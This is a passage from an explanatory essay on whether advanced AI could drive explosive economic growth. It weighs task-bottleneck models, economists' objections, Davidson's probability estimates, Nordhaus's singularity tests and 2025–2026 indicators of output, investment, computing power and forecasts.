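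The explanation is less useful if history is a sequence of growth modes. AI that replaces workers could still start a new mode, as Hanson has proposed, but it would not be restoring the cause of past acceleration. We therefore couldn't use the centuries before 1880 as a precedent, and would have to rely on models in which capital replaces labour.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

All of these models give a much less dramatic result if AI can do most tasks but not all. Suppose a carpenter spends half an hour cutting the wood for each stool and half an hour assembling it. A machine that cuts ten times as fast reduces the time per stool from 60 minutes to 33, so the carpenter makes 1.8 times as many stools. A machine that cuts instantly only doubles production, because assembly still takes half an hour.

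Charles Jones, the Stanford economist whose work on AI and growth came up earlier, has developed this idea with his colleague Christopher Tonetti. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes:

output is multiplied by (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is those tasks' share of the economy's costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In the carpenter example, s and σ are both 0.5. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and output stays finite however good the machines are at the other tasks.

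| Share of the economy with infinite productivity | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 4 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 400 |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They treat estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, as an upper limit for σ. They also note that the share of US business income going to the owners of computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though chips now have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share on them as they became cheaper.

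The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the people AI replaces don't move to the remaining tasks, where they would raise output further. The result also depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured directly for tasks that AI might do. At σ = 0.67, making half of the economy infinitely productive raises output fourfold.

A fourfold rise is enough for about five years of growth at 30%, if automation happens that quickly. Spread over 20 years, it adds about 7 percentage points a year. Erdil and Besiroglu count such a burst of rapid automation as a separate route to explosive growth, even if growth later slows. With σ at 0.3, the corresponding rise would be 35%, enough for little more than a year of growth at 30%.

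### How quickly bottlenecks could disappear

A fixed list of automated tasks leaves out the possibility that AI helps to automate the rest. Jones and Tonetti therefore built a model in which automation produces more ideas and ideas lead to more automation. They first used answers from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how many essential tasks machines had taken over, an exercise they call a "heroic measurement". By this estimate, the share of tasks done by machines in US business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

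Past automation didn't raise the growth rate, but it may have kept growth from collapsing. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. The benefit comes from moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster.

They then simulate two futures. In the first, machines keep taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, roughly the past rate. Growth rises only to 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is just 13% higher than with constant growth. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and automation starts at 4% a year. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

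Although the authors stress how slow the explosion is, growth in their fast case exceeds 30% several decades before 2100. In a May 2026 talk based on *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones presented a later run of the model in which growth in the fast case reaches 13% by 2040. The authors warn in their paper that its numbers may change.

The slow case is also close to the boundary. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate measure of feedback, in which growth eventually explodes if the result is above 1:

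feedback = (0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3%

This puts the threshold for a growth explosion at an automation rate of about 1.75% a year, almost the same as the 1.7% in the slow case. But a rate just above the threshold would take centuries to produce an explosion, so whether one occurs by 2100 depends on how far AI raises the rate.

Whether a few tasks can never be automated makes a large difference only if automation is fast. If it is slow, the simulated paths with and without such tasks are nearly identical for 75 years. If 5% of tasks always require people and σ is 0.3, infinite productivity at all the others raises output less than fourfold. Growth then falls to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which the model sets at 0.5% a year.

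### Benjamin Jones's doubts about 30% growth

Another economist with the same surname, Benjamin Jones, reviewed Davidson's report and debated it with him. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, he accepts that growth sped up a great deal in the past but considers 30% growth very unlikely. He distrusts the argument that growth has risen tenfold before and could do so again, because the ratio depends on the starting point. A rise to 3% is tenfold from 0.3%, a hundredfold from 0.03%, and infinite from zero. He argues that the record firmly supports the claim that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points.

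Davidson replies much as he does to the objection that 30% growth is outside the observed range. He argues that an economist in 1600 who compared growth rates in percentage points would have wrongly ruled out 3% growth. He agrees that this doesn't prove 30% growth is possible. Benjamin Jones's objection also weakens any argument that uses past ratios to estimate how likely 30% growth is.

He has other doubts about growth of 30% a year, which would raise income per person about 700-fold in 25 years. Americans today earn only about 100 times what a person needs to survive. Such growth would make equipment and skills obsolete very quickly, and their owners would try to stop it. Most people already live in countries that make poor use of existing technology, often because of bad government.

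Automation alone may not improve some services much. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them doesn't get anyone across town faster and may increase traffic. Faster trips require someone to invent a better way to travel. AI might speed up invention, but scientists also need experimental results. If an AI system needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait for people to build one.

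Davidson and Benjamin Jones also disagree about how much output could rise before bottlenecks limit growth. Jones says that infinite productivity in half of all tasks would raise income by 50%, whereas Davidson calculates a fourfold rise. The formula above gives these results when σ is about 0.37 and 0.67, respectively. Davidson adds that AI could then work on things people still want, such as much longer lives. He also suggests that world output could rise a hundredfold if everyone consumed as much as people who now spend $1 million a year. Jones replies that poor countries would first have to solve problems such as corruption and conflict, and he sees no argument for why AI would solve them.

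Their views were closest on duration. Jones finds 30% growth more plausible if it lasts only about a decade, which would still count as explosive growth.

### Whether the remaining bottlenecks would be human

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to their views on bottlenecks. The two groups may agree about what limited substitution between tasks implies but disagree about how long there will be essential tasks that only people can do.

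Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Charles Jones, argues that once machines can do all the tasks that growth requires, it no longer matters how poorly they substitute for people in any one of them. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs, such as rewiring old buildings and caring for dementia patients at night, for several decades. The blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

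The post's evidence is mainly rapid progress on software and other cognitive tasks. Its assumption that physical tasks will follow the same pattern is much less certain. But the post fairly points out that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023 and so include little or none of the effect of recent AI. It also accepts that other limits, such as energy, will slow growth after robots replace workers.

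Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, scarce inputs and a preference for goods made by people, and find none of them decisive. They complain that many critics name a bottleneck without calculating how much growth it would allow. Land, for example, can limit output but still allow a decade of rapid growth first. They argue that a lasting regulatory slowdown would generally need worldwide coordination, which may be hard to maintain while the rewards for using AI are large and the cost of training it falls.

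Davidson adds that countries have an incentive to remove their bottlenecks, since a single country that did so could grow explosively and come to dominate world output. He also notes that some companies already grow by 30% a year and that some biological populations grow faster. These examples show that rapid growth is physically possible, but unlike the world economy, companies and populations can draw on outside resources. Davidson thinks there is a less than 50% chance that a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but says he has spent very little time on the question.

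### Davidson's probabilities and their parts

Davidson's 2021 report gives two figures for the probability of explosive growth by 2100, "above 10%" and "about 30%". The first is the product of two lower limits, 30% for sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time and one in three for an explosion if it does. The second is a central estimate based mainly on corresponding estimates of 45% and 60%. The figures are consistent, but a reader who takes 10% as Davidson's best guess will think him much more sceptical than he is. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the 30% as conditional on advanced AI, but in Davidson's report it is the overall probability.

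Davidson had several estimates of the chance that such AI would arrive by 2080. AI practitioners gave full automation a chance of about 30% or 60%, depending on how the survey worded the question. Cotra's estimate for human-level AI was about 70%, and Davidson's own calculation from comparable technologies gave about 15%. Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

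Davidson continued this work in a 2025 paper with Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek on whether automating AI research would be enough to cause a growth explosion. Jones and Tonetti list the paper among several that highlight the possibility of explosive growth.

Progress in AI since 2021 mainly affects the first part of his estimate, the chance that such AI arrives in time. If that chance is now 90% and the chance that it leads to an explosion is still 60%, the overall chance is 54%. If the chance that it leads to an explosion is instead one in three, the overall chance is 30%. A forecaster persuaded by Benjamin Jones might put that second chance at 5%, which gives less than 5% overall, even with AI that can do almost any job.

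## Whether a coming acceleration should already be visible

Someone who accepts that AI could cause explosive growth may still doubt that it will happen soon, on the grounds that no large industry or national statistic looks unusual yet. The world economy is unlikely to go from 3% growth to 30% overnight, so there should be visible signs if an explosion is near. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* derives one such sign from the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a technological singularity. If self-improving machines are about to make technology advance ever faster, income growth should already be rising.

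### When a missing sign counts as evidence

A missing sign counts much against a claim only if the sign would probably have appeared by now if the claim were true. Suppose only a coming explosion could produce the sign. If it had a 90% chance of doing so by now, the sign's absence has a Bayes factor of 0.1 and lowers a 20% probability of an explosion to about 2%. If the chance was only 10%, the Bayes factor is 0.9 and the probability falls to about 18%.

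Normal statistics today are strong evidence against a growth explosion in the next few years but weak evidence against one this century, because a more distant explosion is less likely to show signs yet. For example, a forecaster might give a 5% chance to an explosion by 2035 and a 25% chance to one between then and 2100, and think that the early explosion would be 80% likely to show in today's statistics and the later one only 5% likely. If the statistics look normal, the chance of the early explosion falls to about 1% and the chance of the later one stays at about 25%, so the total falls from 30% to about 26%.

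### Nordhaus's seven tests

The best-known search for such signs is William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In its model, capital, especially computers and software, gradually replaces labour. Capital's share of income rises, and growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant. The model implies that several statistics should move in particular directions well before growth becomes extreme. Nordhaus checked these predictions against US data that end around 2014.

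| What the test measures | Expected before a singularity | US data |
|---|---|---|
| How easily capital replaces labour | Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Below 1 |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Slowing |
| Wage growth | Rising | Slowing |
| Price of capital goods | Falling fast | Falling slowly, except for computers |
| Capital relative to output | Rising | Falling slightly |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Rising slowly |
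| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising slowly |

Five of the seven tests point away from a singularity. The two shares are moving in the expected direction, but at their observed pace growth would not reach 20% a year until about 2100 at the earliest. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity "is not near".

These results are good evidence that the US economy was not in the early stages of this particular process in 2014, but much weaker evidence about AI in general. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, points out that Nordhaus's model is far from the only possible one. The date of 2100 also assumes that slow trends will continue at their old pace. And the data end before the AI systems that people now argue about existed.

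### A newer set of indicators

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the exercise every month. It tracks 12 indicators, including three of Nordhaus's and new ones such as interest rates and energy use. It drops the ratio of capital to output because a singularity could move it in either direction. The ratio might rise at first, if capital piles up before automation raises output much, but it should fall once machines can do most work, because each unit of capital should then produce more. On that reasoning, the slight fall that Nordhaus counted against a singularity might not be evidence against one.

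For each indicator, the researchers use data up to 2019 to estimate how far it would normally stray from its 2010 level. A reading in the top 5% of that range counts as strong evidence of a transformation, and one in the next 15% as mild evidence. On 1 July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The neutral ones included output growth and both measures of productivity growth.

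If nothing had changed and the indicators were independent, we would expect about 0.6 strong readings and 1.8 mild ones, so the actual count is high. But several indicators are closely related. The two strong readings are for capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, and both shares were already rising before 2019. The method deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence, so these readings don't show that recent AI has changed anything.

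Interest rates should give the earliest warning because they depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer higher interest. An earlier version of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page classed real interest rates as neutral, while the July version classes them as mild evidence of a coming acceleration. Heavy government borrowing can also raise interest rates, so the change is at most a small reason to expect an acceleration.

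### How much warning each picture gives

If growth accelerates smoothly with the size of the economy, it should rise visibly well before an explosion. With the scale effect B at 0.55, growth takes about 30 years to rise from 5% to 30%. World growth is still near 3%, so a forecaster who accepts this model and this value of B should not expect an explosion before the 2050s, even if growth jumped to 5% tomorrow. AI could shorten the warning by strengthening the feedback between the economy's size and its growth. If B rose to 2, the increase from 5% to 30% would take about eight years.

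A new growth mode gives less warning, because it begins in a small part of the economy. Suppose a new sector produces 1% of output and doubles every year, while everything else grows at 3%:

| Years from now | New sector's share of output | Growth of total output over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 7% |
| 4 | 13% | 15% |
| 5 | 22% | 24% |
| 6 | 35% | 37% |

At the start, the new sector adds only about one percentage point to growth, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year. If the sector doubles every year, total growth takes a little over four years to rise from 5% to 30%. If it doubles every two years, the same rise takes 12 years. The sector hardly shows up in the national accounts until it reaches 1% of output. At 0.1% of output, a sector that doubles every year adds only a tenth of a percentage point to growth, yet total growth will reach 30%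 in nine years.

Someone who followed the British cotton trade in the late 18th century could have noticed a change a generation before it was obvious in national output. According to estimates by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, cotton made up less than 3% of British industrial output in 1770. Cotton output grew by about 6% a year in the 1770s and nearly 13% a year in the 1780s. National output grew by only about 0.7% a year from 1760 to 1780 and 1.3% a year from 1780 to 1801, before approaching 2%. But it would have been hard to know from cotton's growth that the wider economy would also speed up, since most fast-growing industries aren't part of a broader acceleration.

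Growth can also rise quickly in economic models of AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a model by Ege Erdil and colleagues in which, on plausible assumptions, world growth could exceed 30% a year in 2045. Growth in 2025 was 3.5%, so the rise would take 20 years.

The objection is therefore strongest against smooth acceleration. To detect a new mode, one would look for a sector that is both growing very fast and becoming a larger share of total output. Falling prices can keep a fast-growing sector's share from rising. If a sector sells twice as much at half the price, its share of spending stays the same, and its contribution to measured growth doesn't increase.

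### Output, productivity and investment in 2025 and 2026

Growth in world output looks normal. The International Monetary Fund, as reported by the Associated Press, puts it at 3.5% in 2025, 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, and puts US growth at 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027. The forecasts assume that the boom in AI demand will moderate, so they are not independent evidence that it will.

The latest American figures are stronger. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the second quarter. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) attributes the upward revision partly to spending on AI infrastructure and software. But quarterly growth is erratic. It was 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth.

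Productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better guide to whether AI is changing how much people can produce. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that US productivity outside farming rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous 12 years but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. So far this is a recovery from a weak period. Productivity in manufacturing, where robots that can build more robots would presumably make a difference, fell by 0.1% over the year.

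Economists disagree about whether AI is already raising US productivity. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the argument that productivity follows a J-curve. Measured productivity falls while firms spend time and money reorganising around a new technology, then rises as they collect the benefits. On this view, the US entered the "harvest phase" in 2025. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* takes the opposite view. It cites an estimate that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier, but only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day. Such light use makes it unlikely that AI explains much of 2025's productivity growth. It also means that the lack of a larger effect is weak evidence of what AI could do if people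 used it heavily.

A fall in workers' share of income could be another early sign. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower labour's share. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put that share at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Tariffs may explain part of the fall, because these figures count taxes on production and imports as part of output, although neither workers nor owners receive them. Haver Analytics, an economic data company, removes these taxes and concludes from data up to early 2026 that a further fall driven by AI "hasn't happened yet".

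Investment looks least like business as usual. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025, up from $155 billion in 2022, and that forecasts for 2026 are roughly double the 2025 figure. The forecast amount would be more than 2% of US GDP, though the firms spend some of it abroad. This investment resembles the invented sector above in size and speed, but it is spending on capacity, not the value of what AI produces. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody later finds a profitable use for it.

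Wachter and Wachter argue that AI investment reveals what the firms making it expect, since they risk bankruptcy if profits don't grow to match. In their model, the spending makes sense if a boom multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. This is evidence that well-informed people expect AI to become much more valuable, but only weak evidence for explosive growth, because a 2.7-fold gain in one small sector would hardly raise total output.

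### Computing power and AI capability

The fastest-growing figures don't measure output or productivity. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023.

METR, which tests AI systems, tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) finds that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. At that time METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months, so the trend has sped up.

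If AI causes a growth explosion by speeding up research, AI companies should notice the speed-up first. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. His remark is more recent than the index, but it is weaker evidence because it isn't a measurement.

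| Measure | Latest figure | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| World GDP | 3.1% growth forecast for 2026 | Output |
| US productivity | 2.4% growth over the year | Output per hour |
| Investment by five technology firms | Roughly doubling in 2026 | Input |
| Computing power of new AI chips | Doubling every nine months | Input |
| Length of tasks AI can complete | Doubling every 3.6 months | Capability |
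| Google DeepMind's capability index | Steady rise, as of October 2026 | Capability |

Inputs and capability are growing rapidly, with little effect yet on total output. We would expect roughly this pattern early in a new growth mode, but also in an investment boom that ends in disappointment, or if bottlenecks keep capable AI from raising output much. The growth in inputs and capability is evidence that transformative AI will eventually arrive, but much weaker evidence about how it would affect economic growth.

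Even with excellent data, an acceleration in AI research might be hard to recognise early. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models AI software that improves in steps, each bringing the next one sooner. It derives how many steps an observer must see to distinguish this acceleration from a steady pace. Suppose each step improves the software by 10%, and the observer accepts a 5% risk of seeing an acceleration that isn't there and a 5% risk of missing one that is. With the feedback strength the paper uses for illustration, the observer then needs about 29 steps. By that point the software is about 15 times better, and on average two-thirds of the time to the model's explosion has passed. With steps of 1%, the observer needs about 130 steps, but on average only two-fifths of the time has passed.

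This observer knows the starting pace, the strength of the feedback and the date of every improvement. People outside AI companies see only occasional product releases and test results, so they would need longer to detect an acceleration. A steady index at one company is therefore a reason to doubt that a strong feedback loop is well under way, but it can't rule out that one is just beginning.

### What forecasters expect

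Most experts who have given growth forecasts don't expect an explosion. The survey Davidson cited, published in *PNAS* in 2018, had a mean forecast of 2.1% growth a year. It is now mainly of historical interest because nobody prompted the experts to think about AI.

Newer surveys do cover AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a generalist with a strong record of accurate predictions) said 2047. The institute polled them in April and May, months before METR's latest results.

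These dates weaken the case against an explosion based on the lack of early signs. If AI that could transform the economy is more than 20 years away, we should expect normal growth in 2026 whether or not an explosion follows. A sceptic who argues that such AI is far off therefore greatly weakens the argument that its effects should already be visible.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the 2026 survey described in the first section, is more relevant to the burden of proof. The experts forecast growth of only around 4% even with rapid AI progress, so their doubts are about how much AI would raise growth as well as when it will arrive.

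We can treat this doubt as evidence too. Suppose experts would be 95% likely to give such cautious forecasts if no explosion were coming this century, and 60% likely if one were. The second figure is high because economists rely heavily on recent growth and nobody has seen an economy with such AI. The Bayes factor for an explosion is then about 0.63, which lowers the roughly 12% chance from the previous section's invented example to about 8%. The Bayes factor needed to reach 50% rises from about 8 to about 12.

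A forecaster who trusts economists more might think they have only a 20% chance of missing a coming explosion. The chance of an explosion then falls to about 3%, and the factor needed rises to about 36. That much trust is justified only if economists have reasons for doubt beyond the steady growth record, which the example has already counted. One such reason is their knowledge of how slowly firms adopt new technology and which tasks resist automation. But the few economists who have modelled full automation in detail often find that growth could rise dramatically, so the profession's doubt is not a settled finding about that case.
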